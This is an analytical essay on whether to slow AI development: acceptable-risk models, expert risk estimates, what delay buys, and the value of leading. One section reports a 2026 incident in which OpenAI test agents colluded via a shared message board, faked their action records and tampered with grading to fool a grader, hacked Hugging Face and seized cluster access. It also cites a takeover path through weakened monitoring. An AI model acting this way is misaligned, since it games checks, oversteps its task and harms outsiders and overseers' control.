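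If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If AI carries a 2% risk per year instead of 1%, they should never start, because the loss of 12% is already higher than the gain.

Jones's second model has a single moment of danger, when people first adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking at that moment, both for growth of 10% a year and, as an extreme case, for immediate infinite income. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

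| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1%, partly because it would add little to the value of a year of life. Jones's figures put that value at 6 at today's average US consumption and at most 7 at any income. A rise from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also raise the value over time, and in Jones's calculation it provides half of the improvement, which cuts the limit to 7.1%.

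Extra years of life don't lose value in this model the way extra income does, so people should be willing to accept some chance of dying now for a good chance of living twice as long. Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk also come from longer lives. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on whether AI would greatly extend people's lives, and a lab that promises only prosperity can justify far less risk.

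Growiec and Prettner also compare the highest risk worth taking at different values of γ. They assume that AI raises growth to 30%, that people discount the future at 3% a year, and that a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. The highest risk worth taking is then 45% when γ is 1 and about one in 100,000 when γ is 2.

That second figure is implausible. In their formula, life has no value when consumption is 1, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. People who valued their lives that highly would never accept the risk of driving to work. When γ is 1, a year of life is worth about 11 times a year's consumption, which is much closer to how people behave.

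But that version also has odd results. Under it, 42 years of 30% annual growth would be worth having even if humanity were certain to go extinct at the end. Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, their consumption would return to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. In both cases, the assumed growth is so fast that it outweighs every other factor.

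### What people would pay for safety

Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they decide, for example, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) points out that, by that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000.

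The same price gives a rough limit on the risk worth taking. If AI added $10,000 a year to everyone's consumption for 40 years, each person would gain $400,000, enough to justify a risk of about 4%. The true limit would be lower, because much of the gain would arrive decades from now and because people demand more money per percentage point of risk as the risk grows.

Jones uses the figure to answer a different question. He assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. In his main example, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

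Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in about a third, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States' response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, reduced its output by nearly 4%, although Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

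These results leave out any benefit to future generations. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, the best level of spending in the main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live happy lives if humanity settled other parts of the universe. Every year of delay prevents some of those lives. Yet he concluded that someone who wants to maximize happiness should try to make technological development safe rather than fast.

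To see why, suppose a good future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that value, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom's later model can give the opposite result, that waiting a few years does more harm than good. The two results are compatible because the later model deliberately leaves out everyone who has not yet been born.

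The argument supports delaying AI but not abandoning it permanently. If settling the universe requires very advanced technology, never developing it would also lose most of the future.

Jones found a case in which caring more about the future justifies a larger risk. With γ at 2 and infinite income, giving more weight to the future raises the largest acceptable risk from 30% to 91% if AI doubles lifespans, because every later generation would also live twice as long. If AI doesn't extend lives, the same change lowers the largest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But the 91% limit depends on comparing AI with a world where people never get longer lives. If waiting a few decades would bring the same benefits at a lower risk, nearly all future generations would gain from the wait.

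People who argue for delay also usually assume that human extinction would end everything valuable. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would do that, but an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilization of its own. If its members were conscious and had good lives, much of the value that utilitarians want to protect could survive. Utilitarians who give equal weight to all conscious beings can't assume that a human future is better just because it is human.

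They might also think so because AI systems might not be conscious, or might pursue goals that create little happiness or a lot of suffering. These claims need evidence, and without it, the case for delay may depend on a preference for our own species. Many people readily admit to that preference and think humanity's survival matters in itself.

The size of the future makes this disagreement very important. If there is a 50% chance that an AI civilization would be worthless, and otherwise it would be as good as ours, replacing humanity would still lose half the expected value of the future, far more than a short delay would. The argument fails only if the possibility that an AI civilization would be better than ours makes up for the possibility that it would be worse, and nobody knows enough about such a civilization to say whether it does. If the two did cancel out, the interests of people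 alive today would matter much more to the decision, and many of them would benefit from getting AGI sooner.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom's approach has an uncomfortable consequence even for people who care only about the present generation. He notes that the risk in his model could also represent the share of the population that dies. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Few people would approve of killing nearly eight billion people to extend the lives of the rest. Yet the gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

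Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In reply to this objection, he has added that the 97% limit is the risk below which launching would increase life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. The simple model ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years, so he goes on to build others. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

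This is a good answer to anyone who quotes the 97% figure as a recommendation. It is less convincing as a defense of the later models, in which launching can still be the best choice at a very high risk. In the second row of the timing table, the best choice without discounting is to launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which could lower the risk they would accept.

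Another weakness is that Bostrom's analysis treats death as the worst outcome. He observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people should perhaps accept a higher chance of misalignment than his limits suggest. But an AI, or the people who command it, could permanently control the survivors. If the survivors' lives were bad enough, the possibility of survival would be a reason to accept less risk.

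### Other things people value

Most people want more than a long, healthy life for themselves. They want their children to do well, they may want to live in a world they can understand, and many would be horrified by the end of humanity even if they were going to die soon. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

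Bostrom does consider concern for other people. Grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This covers only concern for people who are already alive and leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

In reply to critics, he has described concern for existing people as one part of a more complicated ethical view, worth studying separately. He has also argued that voters and governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. They spend much more on services for today's population than on preventing climate change, and leave large debts to future generations.

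Government budgets show that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but government plans to store nuclear waste safely for centuries suggest that they still give them some. Because the future could be so large, even a little concern for it can outweigh the benefits of an earlier launch. Bostrom's results are therefore most useful for estimating the real loss that a delay would cause for people alive today, but they can't establish whether the delay would be worth it overall.

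### Consent

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's right to refuse. A surgeon can't operate without consent, even if the operation would increase the patient's life expectancy, and a lab that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone at once. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" as a minimum.

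Calculating people's interests can't replace asking them, although Bostrom could say that he wasn't recommending that anyone act without their permission. As he points out, an old person in poor health and a healthy 20-year-old have good reasons to want different launch dates. An average across the population hides that conflict, and a company that relied on the average would be choosing the date for both of them.

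A delay has the same problem, because the people who would die during it may not have agreed to wait. Either way, someone has to decide without everyone's consent. But a majority who decided to wait could change their minds a year later, while nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. That is a good reason to require broader consent for launching than for waiting.

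## Estimating the chance of catastrophe, and what extra time buys

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only alongside an estimate of the actual risk. Published estimates range from about 0.1% to 70%, partly because people are answering different questions. Even with a reliable estimate, we couldn't decide whether to slow down without also knowing how much of the danger comes from haste and how much a year of extra time would remove.

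### The estimates

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the researchers' answers to one of the survey's questions with those of an audience at Harvard. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers.

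Two other sets of estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it surveyed a larger panel in May and June 2026.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median estimate |
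|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| Harvard audience | The same, if AI development continues unimpeded | None | 40–60% (mean 50.5%) |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% (middle 90% of answers: 3.5–15.8%) |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
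| Skeptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI experts on the panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, tests for this in its *FAQ* by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. That makes a large bias unlikely, but it also gives some reason to doubt the forecast, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. AI Impacts recommends treating the figures as rough estimates.

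The Harvard audience shows how much the choice of respondents can matter, since people who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. The close agreement among language models is also weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same writing and can repeat its mistakes.

Some people at the labs have given higher figures than the typical researcher. Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three more recent estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI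 and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they may not be typical of their colleagues, because those who see little danger have less reason to give a number publicly.

### Why the estimates differ

The researchers and the panel define catastrophe differently, and the difference matters a great deal. If an AI took permanent control but left everyone alive, that would be a catastrophe under the researchers' definition but not the panel's. A war fought with AI weapons that killed a billion people might count under the panel's definition, but not under the researchers' if humanity recovered.

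The period an estimate covers also matters. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% in every decade, the total risk by 2100 would be 54%, so someone who estimates 10% for the next ten years may be more worried than someone who estimates 20% for the century.

Estimates also depend on the precautions each person assumes. Someone who accepts Williams's 70%, but sees an even chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%. Someone else may agree that AI would be very dangerous without government intervention, but give a low figure because they expect governments to step in after a smaller disaster. The panelists disagreed about whether this would happen, with some expecting warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

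Expectations about the speed of AI explain some of the rest. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. Someone who expects it in 2028 will see more danger in the next decade.

Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past cases. A weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 10% of those days. We know of no other civilizations that built AGI, and we will observe only our own case, which may leave no survivors to check the estimates. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, since the systems people worry about don't exist yet.

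We can at least check forecasts about AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. In May, with more than seven months left, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. If the panel also expects AGI too late, its estimates of the chance of catastrophe in the next few decades are probably too low. Its slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, already looks unlikely, so the 10% figure is more relevant than the 2%.

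Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe, so the best anyone can do for now is to repeat the calculation with several risks, say 2%, 10% and 30%, and see whether a decision that looks good at 2% still looks good at the higher risks.

### The cost of haste and the value of a year

A 10% risk of catastrophe could mean that careful developers would be perfectly safe and careless ones are creating all the danger. It could also mean that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that going slowly would barely help. These cases call for opposite decisions, so we can't decide from the total risk alone.

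The panel's two figures come closest to measuring the effect of speed. Its risk estimate for 2100 is eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. But the slow scenario also has weaker AI in 2030, which is safer regardless of how well people prepare. A slowdown that only delayed the same systems might reduce the risk by much less than eight points.

In Bostrom's falling-risk curve, research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. The curve can be used to separate the effects of haste and delay. Suppose launching AGI today would carry a 32% risk of catastrophe, and racing would produce AGI in three years. What would a two-year delay achieve?

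| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after 3 years | Risk after 5 years | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.0% | 30.4% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 23.3% | 18.9% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 16.4% | 10.5% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.26% | 0.01% | 0.25 |

The delay is worth most when research removes about 22% of the risk each year. As in Bostrom's model, extra time does little to reduce the risk if research is very slow, and little risk is left to remove if research is very fast.

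The table assumes that racing changes only the launch date. Suppose it also diverts people and computing power from safety, so that research removes 10% of the risk each year instead of 20%. The risk after three years is then 23.3% instead of 16.4%, or 6.9 percentage points higher. Restoring the higher rate and waiting two more years would bring the risk down to 10.5%, a total reduction of 12.8 points. More than half of that reduction comes from the faster safety research, and a lab could get some of that benefit without moving the launch date.

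Someone who thinks rates of 1%, 20% and 80% are equally likely should expect the two-year delay to reduce the risk by a little over 2 percentage points.

The curve also assumes that risk falls over time, which isn't guaranteed. It shows the danger of launching the same system at different dates, but labs will keep making their systems more powerful. If capabilities grow faster than safety research, each year's newest model could be more dangerous than the last. The events of 2026 give some reason to worry about this.

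### What happened at Hugging Face

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of AI systems causing large-scale trouble without anyone telling them to. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Most of what follows comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

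OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Beginning on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Most of those later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

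ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be hacked in the required way. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these programs discovered that it could leave messages in a software storage system the agents shared. It asked for help, and others soon replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would inspect their records and fail them for cheating. So they tried to deceive the grader by swapping the programs for easier ones, altering the records of their own actions, and tampering with the grading. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the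 group useful information.

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task but went ahead because it might help their "peers".

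The agents could have cheated without doing any of this, because OpenAI's version of the test had no grader that read the records. They could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

Many of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Other agents continued to attack OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents had full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters by July 19, when its security monitoring raised the alarm.

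The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data on its platform, according to The Record, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

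### How much the incident should worry us

Since July, it has been much harder to doubt that agents would organize themselves on this scale without instructions, though that doubt was reasonable before. The incident also shows that a strong drive to pass a test can be enough to lead an AI to attack outsiders, even without a grand ambition. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, and METR has documented dozens of other cases of misbehavior across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

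There is no evidence that the agents wanted to take over anything for its own sake. In every case METR examined, the agents' stated reason for altering records was to fool the automated grader, not people. METR didn't study whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its investigation covered events only through July 13, before the worst of the break-in at OpenAI.

The investigators' methods also leave some doubt. They had about 1,300 extremely long records to read, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made frequent mistakes. It was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records contained faked commands. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

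Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes the most alarming view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, starting from the cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She thinks agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken monitoring as the company handed them more of its work. Cotra's 50% measures how far the agents' behavior has come, not the probability of a takeover. The remaining steps may also be much harder than the ones so far, particularly if people are looking for them.

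Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks that talk of machines going rogue places too little blame on the company. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's missed warnings support her argument. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the same activity, but those on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the storage system, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

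If Khlaaf's explanation is right, the mistakes were ordinary ones that engineering can fix, and the first months of extra care could reduce the risk a good deal. But it is also a reason to expect more accidents in a race, when staff have less time to follow up on a strange alert. Better isolation also wouldn't remove the models' tendency to cheat. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that some kinds had become more common as training went on.

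### How long would be long enough?

Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" if labs used the time for alignment, though he doesn't say by how much. He adds that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

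Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low will take many years, even if AI helps with the research. He doesn't think researchers are close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

These views are closer than they sound, because greatly reducing a risk is easier than making it very small. On the curve above, if research halves the risk every year, a two-year delay cuts it from 32% to 8%, which is a great reduction, but getting down to 1% takes five years. If research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay cuts it to 20.5%, and reaching 1% takes more than 15 years. Amodei's claim therefore holds only if research is fast, while Lifland's could be true at either rate,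 depending on what counts as "very small".

Neither of them has measured the rate, and the incident doesn't establish what it is. As Amodei says, the incident gave researchers a lot to study, but finding a problem doesn't fix it. Cotra's comparison suggests that the problem grew quickly in the six months before July, while safety research was already under way. Counting on halving the risk every year would be unwise until someone has shown that newer, more capable models reliably behave better under pressure.

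Even a year's delay may be hard to get. Amodei has suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Lifland estimates this would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. If research removes 20% of the risk each year, a four-month delay would remove only about 7% of it.

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.12%, as the skeptics estimated, a delay can reduce it by at most 0.12 percentage points. About 1.5% of people die in any two years. If earlier AI would save even a tenth of them, or 0.15% of people, a two-year delay would cause more deaths among people alive today than it prevented.

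The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a broader case for that optimism. It argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly, and that people will stay in control throughout. Society would then get most of the extra time it needs without anyone slowing the research. That is plausible for dangers that come from using AI widely, such as handing it control of banks or power grids. But slow adoption offers little protection against an accident in the lab. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model that no business had adopted and that OpenAI never intended to release.

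## Valuing being first

A lab that slows down for safety may let a rival overtake it, and how much it would lose depends on the value of being first. Profits alone might not be worth much, since rivals could compete them away within a year or two. But many people who want their company or country to win expect AI to speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage.

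### How a small lead could grow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI system's rate of improvement depends on the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Later the AI does most of the work, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress accelerates unless the remaining improvements get harder just as quickly. Bostrom thought that if AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, one project would probably complete the transition before any other began it, and could then dominate the world. If the transition took decades, he thought several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

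Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has tried to put numbers on this. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model what happens once AI can do all the research that goes into AI software. The most important number in such a model is r, the returns to research. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software becomes twice as efficient r times over. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so the work speeds up as it goes. In the simplest version, with a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes this many times as long as the one before:

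2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes a month. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and the first ten take a little over six months. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and the first ten take about four and a half years. Nobody has measured r well enough to rule out either value.

Davidson and Houlden's best guess is slightly above 1. Their full model also includes a limit on how efficient software can get, and assumes that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the results. They think there is about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

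### What could slow it down

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple model of this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It treats labor and computing for experiments as equally important, so a lab with a fixed number of chips needs four times as much labor to improve its software twice as fast. Labs also make progress by training each new model with more computing power. To double its overall rate of progress without buying chips any faster, a lab has to improve its software two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labor.

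Even this may be too optimistic, because in Cotra's formula enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If some experiments must run at full scale and take three months each, a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait three months for the results.

Another Forethought paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguishes between improving software, improving chip technology and building more chips. Better software can run on existing chips the same day, but a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A lab could therefore gain a huge lead in software long before it, or its government, had many more chips, robots or weapons than anyone else.

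### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its closest rival. The table shows the gap between them, in months of progress at today's speed. In the second column, neither lab speeds up. In the third, the leader speeds up five-fold today and the follower never does. In the last, the follower also speeds up five-fold, but only when it reaches the leader's present level, six months from now.

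| Months from now | Neither speeds up | Only the leader speeds up | Follower speeds up six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 54 | 30 |

In the last column, the follower always stays six months behind the leader, but those six months now bring two and a half years' worth of progress. Whether that is enough to dominate a rival depends on what an AI that much more advanced could do to the rival, and on whether the leader acts before the follower catches up.

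These figures assume that progress itself becomes five times as fast. If instead the researchers' work becomes five times as fast, Cotra's assumptions imply that progress would be only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the gap after six months would be 10 or 11 months instead of 30. For progress to be five times as fast, the lab's researchers would need to work roughly 50 to 80 times as fast.

### Evidence of a speed-up

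METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is the best evidence that something like this has started. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, calls it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, because they have used up the easier ideas and need more help to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

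People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but self-reports can still be wrong. METR's Thomas Kwa bases a more cautious estimate on the eight-fold rise in code produced per person at Anthropic. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Kwa concludes that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done.

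The doubling of overall progress is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

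OpenAI's data seem to show an even sharper change. Labs first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors as "loss". OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

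Loss is falling seven times as fast, but models' abilities may not be improving as quickly. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves this stage out entirely.

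OpenAI's curve may also have a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the jump was a one-time catch-up by people. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

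Anthropic's speed-up might also be a one-time change. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each lab has sped up once, and none is moving at four times the old speed. Anthropic may have mastered the same kind of training a year later.

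The value of a lead depends on what caused the speed-ups. If training methods caused both, each lab moves faster for a while and then the others catch up. If AI caused Anthropic's, we should expect the company to keep accelerating as its models improve. METR saw confidential evidence for the second explanation that nostalgebraist didn't, which is a good reason to lean towards it, but either explanation would predict a year of roughly steady progress at double speed.

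### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI's record of the best score on its index, by release date, shows no lab pulling away from the others up to the summer of 2026. One lab should be pulling away if small leads were already growing into large ones.

| Lab that took the lead | Model | Release date | Time until another lab passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 6½ months |
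| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 7 months |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Still ahead in early August |

OpenAI stayed ahead for months at a time only by releasing better models before anyone passed the old ones. The margins were also small. Anthropic's Fable 5 beat OpenAI's best model by 0.8 points. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so that lead equaled about three weeks of progress. The uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the lead. When Anthropic set another record in November, OpenAI matched it within days.

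However, the index covers only models the public can use. Labs keep stronger models for internal use, and a lab that wanted to use AI to pull ahead in research would have good reason to do so secretly. Close scores on public models are strong evidence that no lab had an overwhelming lead when the labs built them, but much weaker evidence about what the labs have now.

### How a lead is lost

Google had the longest head start. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then built ChatGPT on it. Google caught up and by some measures took the lead, but fell behind again in 2026, as Siegler (2026) recounts in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*.

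Published research still helps followers a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the best public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given result 3.7-fold, and better data cut it 12-fold. If the two gains multiply, a newcomer could cut the computing it needs 44-fold without discovering anything itself. The experiment used small models and fairly easy tests, so the figure for frontier models could be quite different.

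Keeping a method secret gives a lab limited protection, because rivals can see from a successful product what is worth trying. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it disclosed little about how it had trained them. On Epoch's index, a Google reasoning model matched the early version, o1-preview, in just over four months, and an Anthropic model had clearly passed it a month later.

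Employees also take ideas with them when they move. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and all eight researchers who wrote Google's transformer paper eventually left the company. Even if a lab forbids people to take documents, they still remember which experiments failed, which can save a rival months of work.

Theft is faster than any of this. Whoever copies a model's trained parameters has the whole model and, if it can do AI research, can use it for that too. The thief would still need enough chips to run it. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, so a determined intelligence service might be able to as well. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation.

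Labs believe their secrets are valuable. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A leader that stopped publishing and kept its best models inside the company would close off several of these routes, so leads could last longer than they have so far. But it would also give up revenue from those models, which few labs could afford to do for long.

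### From a research lead to domination

Having the best AI researchers does not mean ruling the world. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one. It didn't use that monopoly to take over the world or stop Stalin from building a bomb, partly because it chose not to try. It also had few bombs at first, and a war against the Soviet Union would have brought enormous losses even with them.

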